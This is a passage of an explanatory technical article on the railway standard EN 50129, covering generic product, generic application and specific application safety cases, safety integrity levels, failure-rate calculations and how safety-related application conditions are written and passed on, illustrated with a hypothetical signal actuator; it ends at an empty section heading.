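# Generic product and generic application safety cases under the railway standard EN 50129

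## What EN 50129 requires and the three kinds of safety case

EN 50129 is the European standard for safety-related electronic systems in railway signalling. It sets out the evidence a supplier must present before a railway may rely on such a system. The newest edition is *EN 50129:2026*, published by the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC, 2026). The previous edition, which the Dutch standards institute NEN (2018) publishes as NEN-EN 50129, remains in use for the time being. In both editions, the evidence goes into a safety case, which is a documented demonstration that a product or system meets its specified safety requirements. Suppliers sell much the same equipment to many railways, so the standard lets them make part of that demonstration once and reuse it across projects.

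A signalling system keeps train movements safe by sending instructions or warnings to trains and trackside equipment. At a station, its core is the interlocking, which prevents conflicting train routes. For example, a signaller might request a route from platform 1 to the single track out of the station. The interlocking clears the signal only if the track ahead is free, the points (movable rails that steer trains between tracks) are correctly set and locked, and no other route crosses this one. It then rejects every conflicting request until the train has passed.

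In a mechanical interlocking, metal bars physically stop the signaller from pulling two conflicting levers, and an inspector can watch them do it. An electronic interlocking uses processors, software and data about the station, so an inspector learns very little by watching it. Testing isn't enough either. CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023* (2023), the companion standard on railway software, states in its introduction that there is no known way to prove reasonably complex safety-related software free of faults, especially faults of specification and design. Trust in the equipment therefore has to rest partly on how it was built. Clause 5.1 of EN 50129 (2018 edition) makes acceptance depend on sound quality management, sound safety management and technical evidence for the design, all of which the safety case must document.

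### Hazards, rates and levels

Clause 3.1.21 of the NEN text defines a hazard as a "condition that could lead to an accident". For example, a signal that shows proceed towards an occupied track is a hazard, and the collision that may follow is the accident. The supplier of an interlocking has considerable control over how often the signal is wrong but very little over what happens next, which depends on speed, traffic and whether the driver sees the other train in time.

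Annex A divides responsibility between railway and supplier at the same point. The interface between them is a list of hazards, each with a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate per hour at which that hazard may occur. The railway duty holder, the body with overall accountability for operating a railway system, is responsible for setting these rates. EN 50129 does not specify them. The duty holder can derive them by estimating the risk explicitly, comparing the new system with existing ones, or using a qualitative method. If the duty holder provides no rates, the supplier proposes them or the two work them out together.

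The supplier's engineers then trace each hazard back to the functions whose failure would cause it, and give each function a tolerable functional failure rate. Where a single function causes the hazard, as in the standard's example of moving a set of points, this rate equals the tolerable rate for the hazard. The functional failure rate determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL), one of four levels that set how demanding its safety requirements are. The last column of the table below converts the rates into years for one function running continuously.

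| SIL | Tolerable functional failure rate per hour | One failure in roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

Safety-related functions with a target less demanding than SIL 1 fall under a lighter category, Basic Integrity. There is no level above SIL 4, so for a target stricter than 10⁻⁹ the supplier must either divide the function into independent parts or meet SIL 4 and add other technical or operational measures.

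### Why only random faults get a number

Equipment can fail because of random or systematic faults. A random fault occurs when a component breaks unpredictably. A systematic fault is caused by a mistake in specifying, designing, installing or maintaining the equipment, and it stays in the system until particular circumstances trigger it.

The numbers in a safety case cover random faults, because for hardware components there are data on how often they fail and in what way, and engineers can calculate with them. Annex B gives a formula for two identical units that both have to fail before the output becomes dangerous:

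FFR ≈ 2 × FR² × SDT

FFR is the hazardous failure rate of the pair, FR is the failure rate of one unit, and SDT is the "safe down time", the time it takes to detect a fault and force a safe state. Two units that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with a safe down time of one hour, give an FFR of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which narrowly misses the SIL 4 band. Cutting the safe down time to six minutes would reduce the FFR to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a fault instead lies undetected for 1,000 hours, until a maintenance visit, the pair is only about ten times better than a single unit, and the approximation starts to become inaccurate.

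If both units run software written to a specification that overlooks one conflicting route, both will clear the signal and their outputs will agree. The formula doesn't apply here, because it holds only if engineers can neglect dangerous failures with a common cause. There are also no tabulated rates for how often specification writers overlook a route.

For systematic faults, Annex A therefore relies on prescribed practice. Each SIL has a set of methods, tools and techniques, along with requirements for quality and safety management. By convention, a team that has followed the measures for its SIL need not consider systematic failures again when it shows that the target rate is met. A calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a SIL 4 function covers the hardware, and does not show that the whole function, software included, would fail only once in 114,000 years. Whether design errors are rare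 enough is a judgement about the process, for which the annex claims only "an appropriate level of confidence". To claim a SIL, a supplier must both meet the target rate and follow the prescribed methods.

### Who judges the case

The duty holder grants safety acceptance. It is typically a railway undertaking (a company that runs trains) or an infrastructure manager, as CENELEC noted in the November 2024 draft of the new edition. Owners, operators and maintainers sometimes split the accountability. A separate body, the safety authority, authorises the operation of the system. EN 50129 does not set the authority's procedure, and the legal framework may add conditions.

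Before accepting anything, the duty holder needs an assessment from an independent safety assessor, a person or body separate from design and operation that judges whether the system is fit for its purpose in terms of safety. Under clause 5.3.15 of the 2018 edition, the assessor also checks compliance with the standard and how the safety process was carried out. Besides reading the documents, the assessor may choose to interview staff, audit, witness tests or inspect equipment.

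The independent assessor must be outside the project team and may not report to the project manager. But clause 5.3.4.2 allows the assessor to belong to any stakeholder organisation, such as the supplier. The supplier can therefore employ the assessor, subject to acceptance by the duty holder or within the legal framework.

The duty holder receives the assessor's report, the safety case, the system requirements, the safety requirements and the results of the risk assessment. Under clause 8.1, these five together are the evidence for acceptance.

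### The neighbouring standards and the two editions

EN 50129 covers the signalling system as a whole and its hardware. It relies on EN 50126 for the life cycle, the sequence of phases from first concept to disposal. According to the Norwegian publisher NEK (2017), Part 1 of EN 50126 defines a process for managing reliability, availability, maintainability and safety together. Part 2 provides the methods for deriving safety requirements and SILs, and NEK (2017) adds that SILs may not be allocated to non-electronic functions. The Estonian publisher EVS (2024) lists a 2024 amendment to Part 1.

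EN 50716 covers software. It replaced EN 50128 and EN 50657 in 2023, and national bodies must withdraw conflicting standards by 30 October 2026. The 2018 edition of EN 50129 refers to EN 50128, and the 2026 edition refers to EN 50716. Software takes on the SIL of the function it performs. EN 50716 requires one set of techniques for SIL 1 and 2 and another for SIL 3 and 4.

EN 50716 also has provisions on artificial intelligence and machine learning. A draft amendment, EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), is meant to clear up misunderstandings about these provisions without changing the technical requirements. According to the notice for the draft, less restrictive provisions are hard to justify for now because standards for verifying and validating machine learning in safety-critical railway use are still at an early stage.

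As for EN 50129 itself, the 2018 edition replaced one from 2003. CENELEC's members approved the new edition on 20 April 2026 and it came out in May. National bodies have until 31 May 2027 to adopt it and until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards, so the two editions will overlap for about three years. The foreword to the new edition names these main changes:

- Clause 5 has updated requirements and guidance on safety qualification tests, which a system undergoes under operational conditions.
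- Clause 6 has updates on safety-related tools and on cybersecurity.
- Clause 7, on the safety case, has updates on cybersecurity, and a large part of clause 7.2 has moved into a table.
- Annex C presents the requirements on electrical insulation more readably.
- Annex E, which lists techniques for each SIL, gains a column for Basic Integrity.

No item on CENELEC's list concerns the division into three kinds of safety case, and clauses 7.3 to 7.5, which set out that division, keep their headings. The text under those headings may still have changed, so a supplier working to the new edition should not rely on the 2018 wording.

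### One station, three safety cases

A figure in clause 7.5 of the NEN text gives two examples of how safety cases can build on one another. Example 2 is the interlocking for a single station, "station #4". It is based on a generic interlocking for a class of similar stations, and the generic interlocking reuses a generic signal actuator, the device that carries out the interlocking's command at the signal. Each of the three has its own safety case.

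The actuator has a generic product safety case, which treats a product independently of any application. Its supplier does not know which station the device will be installed in, or even what kind of system will command it. The supplier therefore has to analyse the device against an assumed context, and the safety case holds only if later users meet its application conditions. The work typically ends with the manufacture of the first equipment, phase 7 of the life cycle. A supplier can obtain approval before any railway has done a risk analysis, but a later project must then show that the device satisfies the tolerable hazard rates from the project's own risk analysis.

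The supplier writes a generic application safety case for the interlocking as a type. This kind of case covers a system meant for a class of applications, so the supplier now knows that the system will control stations of a certain sort under certain signalling principles. The case covers the common hardware, software and data. Unlike a product case, it also has to justify the rules engineers follow to turn the layout of a given station into data the interlocking can use. If those rules are unsound, every station configured with them may have the same error.

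Station 4 needs a specific application safety case, which applies to one installation. It covers the station's design and physical implementation: whether the data match the real tracks and signals, and whether the installers built what the designers drew. The project can refer to the assessments of the actuator and the generic interlocking without repeating them. Other authorities can also accept the two generic cases (cross-acceptance), but clause 8.1 does not allow this for the station's own case.

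A project can omit the generic safety cases. In Example 1 of the same figure, a single specific safety case covers a railway line's interlocking and automatic train control, neither of which has been previously accepted. Clause 7.4 then requires that case to include all the information the generic cases would have supplied.

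## Writing the safety case for a generic product

The supplier of a new signal actuator has to decide early whether to write a generic product safety case or to cover the device in the safety case of the first station that buys it. The generic case takes more work at the start but saves work from the second project on, because later projects need not repeat the assessment. Under clause 8.1 of the 2018 edition, in the NEN text, a railway should base its own acceptance of the device on that assessment. Repeated work of this kind was expensive enough that a European research project, INESS (Integrated European Signalling System), devoted a workstream to it. *The Formal Representation of the Safety Case Processes*, by Müller, Drewes and colleagues, describes the aim as saving operators and suppliers time and money by avoiding unnecessary or redundant procedures.

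Reuse depends on a set of assumptions, which every later project has to check against its own station. According to a note in clause 5.3.13, more generic systems usually need more application conditions, and according to another note, a long list of conditions can make a device laborious to integrate. Customers therefore take on some of the work that the supplier saves, and they repeat it for each project.

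A stand-alone specific case makes more sense when a second customer is unlikely, for example when a railway orders a device for one unusual junction. The engineers then know the actual cables, climate and tolerable hazard rates set by the duty holder, and can analyse those instead of a range of possibilities. If another railway later wants the device, it cannot cross-accept the junction's safety case, and the supplier has to redo the analysis for a wider context.

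### Setting a target without a railway

A station project can start from the duty holder's list of hazards and rates. The actuator's supplier has no such list, so under clause A.4.2.2 the supplier assumes a context, a set of interfaces and the associated hazards. Each assumption becomes an application condition unless the supplier shows that the users' processes already deal with it.

EN 50129 mentions the signal actuator only as an example and gives no design for it, so the details from here on are illustrative. Suppose the device sits in a trackside cabinet on a main line and runs continuously. It receives commands from an interlocking over a data link and switches the signal's red and green lamps. Its interfaces are the data link, the lamp circuits, the power supply and a socket for maintenance staff.

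The supplier identifies hazards by looking at what can go wrong at this boundary. For the station, the hazard is a proceed signal towards an occupied track. The actuator has no information about trains, so its hazard is narrower, namely that the green lamp is lit without a command from the interlocking. In the general terms of Annex A, a cause of a hazard at the level of the whole system is a hazard at the level of the subsystem. The supplier first draws on past experience, for instance with checklists, and then uses systematic "what if" analysis. The list of hazards should stay short. According to a note in the annex, a list of hundreds points to a badly conducted study, except for large undertakings.

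Some entries depend on the railway even at this level. If the red lamp fails and the signal goes dark, the danger depends on what the railway's rules require drivers to do. The supplier might assume that drivers must stop at a dark signal, and this rule becomes part of the assumed context.

Finally the supplier picks a rate, for example 10⁻⁹ per hour for an uncommanded green lamp, the strictest value in the SIL 4 band. The choice is partly a commercial guess about what future customers will demand. Annex A leaves duty holders free to set their rates at any level of detail, so one railway may specify a rate for each signal and another a single rate for a much larger system.

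### The six parts of the safety case

Clause 7.1 prescribes six headings. The table shows how the supplier might fill them for the actuator.

| Part | Content for the signal actuator |
|---|---|
| 1. Definition of system | The device and its boundary, with version numbers and modification status of all requirements, design and application documents |
| 2. Quality management report | Evidence that the quality system worked, such as inspection records, audits, control of purchased parts and staff training |
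| 3. Safety management report | Safety plan, hazard log, safety requirements, results of verification and validation, and proof that the roles were independent |
| 4. Technical safety report | The engineering evidence that the design is safe |
| 5. Related safety cases | References to any safety cases on which the actuator depends, such as that of a bought-in power supply, and proof that the supplier has met their application conditions or passed them on |
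| 6. Conclusion | A summary, and the claim that the actuator is adequately safe if users meet its application conditions |

The safety case can be fairly short. Test records and calculations may stay in separate documents if the supplier references them precisely, explains the concepts and approach in the safety case, and makes the documents available to the independent assessor.

Parts 2 and 3 deal with the people who built the actuator. The supplier's quality management system should comply with ISO 9001, the general quality standard. In the safety management report, the supplier has to show, among other things, that nobody verified or validated their own design. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the validator also must not report to the project manager, because the project manager has a deadline to meet.

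Müller and colleagues found an earlier edition of EN 50129 difficult to turn into process diagrams because it describes the structure of a document more than a sequence of work, and relies heavily on documents that engineers produce under the companion standards. They ended up with six separate process models, one for each part. Suppliers do better to start the safety case before the design is finished, because a hazard log reconstructed at the end cannot show that the hazards influenced the design. Under clause 5.3.5, the safety plan from the early phases should already contain a plan for the safety case, with its scope, structure, authors and timetable.

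### The technical safety report

Part 4 is where the supplier argues that the device itself is safe. Clause 7.2 divides it into six sections.

Section 1 gives an overview of the design and its safety principles, and names the standards it follows, with their editions. A supplier starting in late 2026 can choose between the 2018 and 2026 editions of EN 50129. Estonia withdrew the 2018 edition on 2 June 2026, while BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026) keeps it valid in Britain until the 2029 deadline. According to EVS (2018), the withdrawn edition still carries a presumption of conformity under the EU's railway interoperability law, 2016/797, meaning that authorities presume that equipment built to it meets the legal requirements the edition covers. This presumption lasts until the EU's Official Journal publishes a corresponding amendment.

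In Section 2, the supplier shows that the actuator works correctly when nothing is broken. This section describes the architecture and every interface, including how engineers configure the device, for example for a particular type of lamp. It then traces each operational and safety requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it, and to a test or calculation as evidence. The section also includes the software validation results.

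Section 3 covers what happens when something does break. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the system must stay safe after any credible single hardware fault, and Annex B offers three ways of achieving this:

- In composite fail-safety, at least two independent items perform the function, and the system permits something only if enough of them agree.
- In reactive fail-safety, a single item performs the function while an independent check detects any dangerous fault quickly and forces a safe state.
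- In inherent fail-safety, a single item is enough because none of its credible failure modes is dangerous.

In this example, the actuator uses composite fail-safety. Two channels read the interlocking's command separately, and the green lamp gets current only if both call for it. If the actuator finds a fault in either channel, it switches the signal to red and keeps it there until maintenance staff complete a controlled repair. Further faults before then must not turn the green lamp back on.

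The supplier also has to show that the channels are independent. If they share a circuit board, for instance, a breakdown of the insulation between them could let a fault spread from one to the other. Annex B recommends reinforced insulation, protected interfaces between the channels and measures against electromagnetic cross-talk.

The safety case is valid only within the limits set in Section 4, which cover climate, vibration, altitude, electrical conditions and protection against unauthorised access, whether through the cabinet door or over a network. A station project can look up its own climate and altitude, but the supplier of a generic product has to choose a range wide enough for most customers. The standard notes that signalling equipment doesn't normally operate more than 1,800 metres above sea level, so testing to that height covers most railways but excludes a few mountain lines.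 A duty holder may specify harsher conditions, including salt, weed killer and insects in the housing.

Section 5 lists the application conditions, which cover matters such as configuration, maintenance, operation and disposal.

Section 6 contains the results of safety qualification tests, which take place under operational conditions. A new generic product has not yet been in operation, so its first safety case leaves this section open. If the product needs such tests, the supplier updates the case with evidence from the first station that uses it, which also helps prove the product for later customers. The duty holder at that station agrees the length and extent of the tests with the supplier, and must accept extra precautions and monitoring because the system's safety is not yet fully assured.

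For functions of Basic Integrity, the 2018 edition requires much less. The supplier shows that the functions meet their requirements, justifies the failure rates, specifies the environmental and application conditions, and includes the functions in the qualification tests. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN 50129* (2026), the Slovak printing of the new edition, lists a separate clause 7.6 for the safety report on these functions.

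### Two channels and a self-test

Section 3 of the report must also show that the actuator meets its target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose each channel fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years. A single channel would then miss the target by a factor of 10,000.

With two channels, the green lamp lights wrongly only if both have failed at the same time. Channel A might fail first. Channel B then has to fail within A's safe down time (SDT), before the device has switched the signal to red. This sequence occurs at a rate of FR_A × FR_B × SDT_A. The channels can also fail in the opposite order, so the combined rate is the sum of the two:

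FFR ≈ FR_A × FR_B × (SDT_A + SDT_B)

This is the general formula from Annex B.2.2, rearranged, of which 2 × FR² × SDT is the special case for identical channels. With the same hardware and three different safe down times, the result is:

| Safe down time of each channel | Combined rate per hour | Target of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 10⁻¹⁰ | met with a factor of 10 to spare |
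| 5 hours | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × (5 + 5) = 10⁻⁹ | only just met |
| 24 hours | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × (24 + 24) = 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ | missed |

The safe down time depends on how often the actuator tests itself. If the interlocking triggers a self-test every hour, as required, a fault will on average appear halfway between two tests. The device then takes an average of half an hour to detect it, and the switch to red adds almost no time. If a station's engineers set the test to run every two days instead, the average rises to 24 hours and the actuator no longer meets its target, even though the device itself is unchanged. The formula allows an interval of at most ten hours.

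The supplier can design this test, calculate the interval and make the interval an application condition, but it cannot run the test. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, Annex B recommends detecting such faults by technical means, so the interlocking should trigger the test automatically rather than leave it to a maintenance visit. Lines that close for part of the year need a further condition, because the actuator cannot test itself without power. The annex recommends limiting unpowered periods to 400 times the permissible detection time. This gives a limit of 2,000 hours here, or about twelve weeks.

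The calculation also assumes that the self-test finds every fault that could become dangerous in combination with a second one. The supplier has to show that any faults the test cannot detect are harmless. Experience in service is weak evidence that the self-test finds the faults it should. If no hardware fails during the period of use, the self-test routines have never had to detect a fault, so they do not count as tested (Annex E).

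The formula also doesn't cover failures with a common cause. Even if a power surge disabled both channels only once for every 10,000 failures of a given channel, surges alone would contribute 10⁻⁹ per hour and use up the whole target. The supplier must therefore back the calculation with an analysis of common causes. The failure rates also depend on the temperatures and other stresses on the device in service. Since the supplier doesn't know these, it may assume simplified conditions, as long as this makes the calculated rates higher than the real ones.

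Annex B includes an alternative rule from Germany's Mü8004 principles, which limits the safe down time of two such channels to 1 / (1000 × (FR_A + FR_B)). This rule is laxer for this actuator, although the annex describes it as typically the more conservative. It allows 50 hours, at which the combined rate would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target. With a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the German rule is stricter only if each channel fails less than once in a million hours.

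### Validation and independent assessment

Validation confirms that a system meets the requirements of its intended use. It normally takes place in phase 9 of the life cycle, after installation. Work on a generic product typically ends with phase 7, so without an earlier validation, the first station would receive an unvalidated device. Clause 8.1 therefore requires an additional validation at the end of phase 7, which also covers the manufacture of the first item.

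The timing matters because manufacturing can introduce faults into a good design. The two channels are designed to be independent, but the insulation between them also depends on how the boards are made. By the end of phase 7, the supplier has run its manufacturing process on the first production series and carried out type tests, including tests under environmental stress, so the validator can examine real devices and audit the process that made them. The validation report must identify the exact version and the tools used, and justify every deviation from the expected results. A deviation can lead to a new application condition. For example, if the self-test missed a certain fault below −25 °C, the supplier might require a heated cabinet.

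The independent safety assessor then checks compliance and process and decides whether the actuator is fit for its intended purpose. Fitness for purpose is harder to judge for a generic product because the supplier has assumed the purpose. Clause A.4.1 subjects both the risk assessment and the control of hazards to independent assessment, so the assessor can challenge the assumed context as well as the circuits. An assessor might ask why the supplier expects drivers to stop at a dark signal, whether the interlockings on the market can trigger an hourly test, and what evidence supports the failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

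The assessor's report explains what the assessor did to reach a judgement and may add conditions for operating the device. If the assessor finds a safety concern outside the remit, they should tell the appropriate people as soon as possible. The assessment goes deeper when more is at stake. For Basic Integrity, the assessor evaluates the process only up to the point where the supplier allocates the SIL.

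A favourable report covers the actuator only in its assumed context. If the assessor overlooks a fault that the self-test cannot find, every station that uses the device may be exposed to that fault. This is a good reason to assess a generic product more thoroughly than a one-off device of the same SIL, although the standard sets the depth of evidence according to safety integrity, not the expected number of users.

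### How a generic case goes wrong

A sound calculation doesn't help if the safety case is unclear about where the device ends. Suppose the supplier's system definition doesn't say whether the actuator or the interlocking is responsible for the hourly self-test. The supplier assumes that the interlocking triggers it, the interlocking's engineers assume that the actuator tests itself, and no test takes place. Under Annex B.2.1, the detection time is then the lifetime of the system. Over 20 years, or about 175,000 hours, a channel that fails on average once in 100,000 hours will probably have failed, and the formula no longer applies. By then, having two channels adds little protection, but the signal works normally until the remaining channel also fails.

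Suppose version 2.0 of the actuator needs the interlocking to trigger its self-test, while version 2.1 starts the test by itself. If the safety case identifies the product only as "the signal actuator", a station project can't tell which version it covers, and the stores may hold both. The supplier therefore has to give version numbers in Part 1. When reissuing the case after a change, the supplier also has to refer to a release note that lists the current and previous versions of everything modified. For test reports, clause 5.3.10 requires the versions of the test specification, hardware, software, configuration data and tools, because a pass for an earlier version may no longer be valid.

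A target can also turn out not to suit any real railway. Suppose a station has 20 signals, and its duty holder tolerates a wrongly lit green lamp anywhere in the station at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If 20 actuators each just meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, their combined rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸, twice what the duty holder allows, before the interlocking is counted. If the safety case states only that the device meets its target, the project has to reject it or ask for more evidence. With hourly self-tests, however, the calculated rate for each actuator is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The combined rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁹, which leaves 8 × 10⁻⁹ for the interlocking and the rest of the system. A supplier does better to publish the calculated rate and the test interval used to calculate it, so that each project can work out the total for its own station.

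## Stating application conditions and passing them on

The failure rate calculated for the signal actuator depends on a regular self-test, which the supplier designs but cannot run. The supplier can only write an application condition telling users to run it. An application condition, in full a safety-related application condition (SRAC), is something the user of a product must ensure for its safety case to hold. Clause 5.3.13 of the 2018 edition, in the NEN text, contains the rules for writing these conditions and passing them on. CENELEC's list of main changes in the 2026 edition, which BSI also prints, does not mention application conditions, but the wording of the clause may still have changed.

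### When a supplier has to write a condition

A supplier must state an application condition whenever the product cannot fully meet a safety requirement by itself, because the related hazard then stays open. Version 2.0 of the actuator needs such a condition because it relies on the interlocking to trigger its self-test.

Each condition must be linked to at least one hazard that would arise or become much more likely if nobody complied. Engineers can use this rule to test doubtful entries. Suppose a draft condition requires maintainers to keep the actuator's cabinet free of dust. If dust creates no hazard, the requirement belongs in the manual. If damp dust can bridge the insulation between the two channels, a single fault could disable both. The supplier has then found a hazard that its analysis missed, so it adds the hazard to the hazard log and keeps the condition.

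A supplier doesn't need to state a condition where users already avoid the hazard by following general laws or standards. For example, it need not tell a railway to employ qualified electricians. This exemption is harder to use for a product sold in several countries. The actuator's supplier assumed that drivers stop at a dark signal. A condition would add nothing on a railway whose rules already require this, but the supplier doesn't know every future customer's rules, so it has to state the assumption.

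The finished list goes into Section 5 of the technical safety report, for which clause 7.2 sets minimum topics. Some of them are easy to forget while the device is still in the laboratory:

- The supplier has to describe what the actuator does when power returns after a cut, for example whether the signal stays red until a self-test has passed.
- It has to state which versions of the software work with which versions of the configuration data.
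- It has to justify the safety of test equipment and configuration tools.
- It has to cover the removal of the device, including how staff can replace old actuators in stages while trains keep running.

### What a condition has to contain

Clause 5.3.13 makes these properties mandatory:

- The condition has a unique identifier, at least within the organisation.
- It has a named receiver, which can be a single body or a class such as all maintainers.
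- Its wording is unambiguous, complete, suitable for auditing and understandable without other documents.
- It contains no references to documents that the receiver cannot obtain.
- It is consistent in every language in which it exists.

The clause also recommends that the supplier give each condition a short title and an example of how to comply, remove redundant conditions, and collect the rest in a single separate document. The conditions should also be available in a language that the receiver knows. It is odd that this is only a recommendation, because maintainers can't apply conditions they can't read. A railway that needs a translation should therefore ask for it in the contract.

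The clause includes a template with seven fields. The table below fills it in for three conditions of the actuator. Both the conditions and the actuator are illustrative.

| Field | Self-test | Configuration data | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | ACT-01 | ACT-02 | ACT-03 |
| Title | Self-test every 30 minutes | Independent check of configuration data | Full test after a repair |
| Origin | Failure rate calculation | Hazard analysis of the configuration process | Hazard analysis of maintenance work |
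| Hazard | Green lamp lit without a command, because the second channel fails before the device finds a fault in the first | Green lamp lit without a command, because the device obeys commands meant for another signal | Green lamp lit without a command, because the device returns to service with one channel already faulty |
| Receiver | Designer of the interlocking | Application engineer, who prepares the data for a station | Maintainer |
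| Text | While an actuator has power, the interlocking must send it a self-test command at least every 30 minutes. | Before a signal enters service, a person who did not prepare the data must compare the signal number and lamp type stored in the actuator with the approved signalling plan. | After any repair, run the full self-test on both channels. Release the signal from red only if both pass. |
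| Verification | Record the commands during a 24-hour test of the interlocking | Signed checklist for each signal | Step in the maintenance manual and a signed job record |

The interval in ACT-01 includes a margin. The supplier calculated the failure rate for hourly tests, so if one command gets lost, the gap between two tests is still no longer than an hour.

ACT-02 addresses a human error that the second channel cannot detect. If an engineer swaps the numbers of signals 12 and 14, both channels of the actuator at signal 12 will act on a command meant for signal 14, so they agree and the wrong signal turns green. The person who made the mistake may well overlook it again, so the condition requires someone else to compare the data with the plan.

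The standard recommends tracing, verifying and validating conditions with the same processes as safety requirements. The supplier's validator must also review them. For ACT-03, the validator might watch a technician follow the instruction on a real device and check whether the technician can release the signal without the test. If so, the supplier could change the design so that the actuator itself keeps the signal at red until both channels have passed.

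### From the actuator to the operator

The conclusion of the actuator's safety case has the form of an "if" statement. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ stand for compliance with the three conditions, and S for the claim that the actuator is adequately safe. The supplier has then shown:

A₁ and A₂ and A₃ ⇒ S

The engineers of the generic interlocking need S for their own claim, T, that the interlocking and its signals are adequately safe together. They can close a condition, which means providing evidence that they have met it, or export it again to the next user, completely or in part. If they close A₁ and pass on the other two, they can show:

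A₂ and A₃ and I₁ ⇒ T

Here I₁ is a new condition that comes from the interlocking itself. If the engineers forget A₂, their safety case may look complete, but T no longer follows from it.

An independent assessor can catch such losses by checking that every imported condition in Part 5 of the safety case is either closed or exported in Section 5 of the technical safety report.

The next table follows the three conditions to station 4.

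| Condition | Generic interlocking | Station 4 | Operator and maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-01, self-test | **Closed.** The software sends the command every 30 minutes, and a test report confirms this | The project refers to the interlocking's safety case | No task |
| ACT-02, configuration data | Passed on in part. The supplier provides a procedure and a checklist, but there are no station data to check yet | **Closed.** A second engineer has checked and signed for every signal | No task until the data change |
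| ACT-03, repair | Passed on | Passed on, with the instruction in the station's maintenance manual | **Met at each repair.** The maintainer runs the test and signs the job record |

The interlocking's engineers can close ACT-01 because they have fixed the interval in the generic software. If they had made it configurable for each station, they would have needed a new condition limiting it to at most 30 minutes, and the station's engineers would have had to show that they had met that condition.

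ACT-02 cannot be closed before station 4, since only the station has signal numbers. The generic interlocking still saves the project some work, because the station's engineers can apply an existing procedure instead of inventing one. They keep the signed checklists as part of the evidence gathered on site.

ACT-03 applies for as long as the station operates. The standard requires projects to pass such conditions on to the final user, meaning the operator or maintainer. The station's safety case can show that the maintenance manual contains the instruction, but not that every technician will follow it years later. Clause 8.2 obliges users to follow the procedures for operation, maintenance and safety monitoring after handover.

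Monitoring matters because the assumptions behind the safety case can turn out to be wrong even when everybody complies. Clause 5.3.9 requires a plan that describes what to monitor so that the assumptions remain valid in service. Station 4 might have 20 signals and therefore 40 actuator channels. At the assumed rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for each channel, the maintainer should find about 3.5 such failures a year:

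40 × 10⁻⁵ × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.5

If the self-tests reveal ten failures in a year, chance is an unlikely explanation. The supplier needs to know, because every other station relies on the same failure rate.

*SUBSET-120* (2023), from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), deals with the interface between a train and its on-board train control equipment. Its change history contains an example of a condition passed across an interface. In January 2022 the editors added an "exported constraint to the vehicle" concerning sleeping, a mode for equipment on a locomotive that another one controls remotely. The wording makes clear that whoever builds the vehicle has to deal with the constraint. The previous full release had come out in September 2020, which shows that conditions can appear after users have begun to work with a document. A project that imported the earlier list then has to check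 it again.

### Why generic products need more conditions

According to a note in clause 5.3.13, generic systems have longer lists of application conditions because their conditions of use are unknown. The actuator's supplier, for example, has to limit the lamp types and cable length and require a regular self-test command. If the actuator were meant for a single junction, the supplier could settle these points in the design.

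Customers repeat less work when the supplier closes conditions before passing on the safety case. In an example with invented numbers, an interlocking contains six generic products with 40 conditions each, and a railway installs it at 30 stations. If each station project had to deal with all 240 conditions, the total would be 30 × 240 = 7,200. If the interlocking's supplier closes 180 conditions once, in the generic application safety case, and passes on 60, the total falls to 180 + 30 × 60 = 1,980, leaving aside any new conditions from the interlocking. The 60 conditions repeated at every station account for 1,800 of that total, so removing one of them saves far more effort than removing one that the supplier can close.

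The actuator's supplier can remove conditions by doing more in the design. Version 2.1 starts its own self-test, so no customer has to meet condition ACT-01. The supplier has to develop the new function, analyse its faults and validate the device again. This is usually worthwhile if many projects will use the device, and it also makes the railway less dependent on other people's work. A timer inside the actuator can fail too, but the supplier can analyse how it fails, whereas it can hardly analyse how an engineer at another company might overlook a condition in a list.

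The supplier could also sell the actuator for a narrower purpose, for example only with one family of interlockings that already sends the command. This would shorten the list of conditions but also reduce the number of possible customers. Doing neither is also a commercial risk, because a device labelled "generic" may still have such restrictive conditions on cables, temperature and maintenance that few stations can meet them all.

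Published experience from practitioners is mostly qualitative, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Safety-related Application Conditions*, Bitsch and Gough (2012) observe that railways increasingly build signalling from modules made by different suppliers. This makes it more important to set clear safety boundaries between the modules, which application conditions help to do. They describe the balance between safety and effort by showing how the signalling supplier Thales handled the difficulties of writing and using conditions, and they discuss the consequences for departments throughout the company. The three examples above make such wide consequences plausible, since ACT-01 concerns software designers, ACT-02 the people who prepare station data, and ACT-03 the people who write manuals.

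On a large project, the receivers may not even work for the same company. Crossrail's *System Safety for Complex Projects* reports that the scale and complexity of a new railway across London, whose stations, signalling, platform doors, ventilation, track and power came from many contracts, raised significant challenges for system safety. When a condition passes from one contract to another, the engineers who receive it may have no budget for complying with it, and a late condition can lead to a dispute over payment. An integrator has good reason to ask for the full list of conditions before choosing a product, because the price of the device alone is a poor guide to the cost of installing it safely.

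A supplier can make its application conditions easier to meet by also providing the means to comply with them. *SIL4 Data Center*, a research report from the German digital railway programme Digitale Schiene Deutschland, describes a computing platform on which other suppliers' safety applications can run. The description of the platform's interface for applications has a section on specific SRACs alongside sections on development tools, a test kit and tools for handling configuration data. A test kit that checks compliance automatically would save each application developer from devising a test.

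Sorting the conditions also helps. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2009), an application guide to the previous edition of EN 50129, had one figure on classifying conditions and another on managing exported constraints. CENELEC withdrew the guide in 2018. Clause 5.3.13 contains rules for managing conditions but doesn't divide them into classes. In practice, a project can sort the list by the receiver field and give maintainers only the entries meant for them.

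### Badly written conditions

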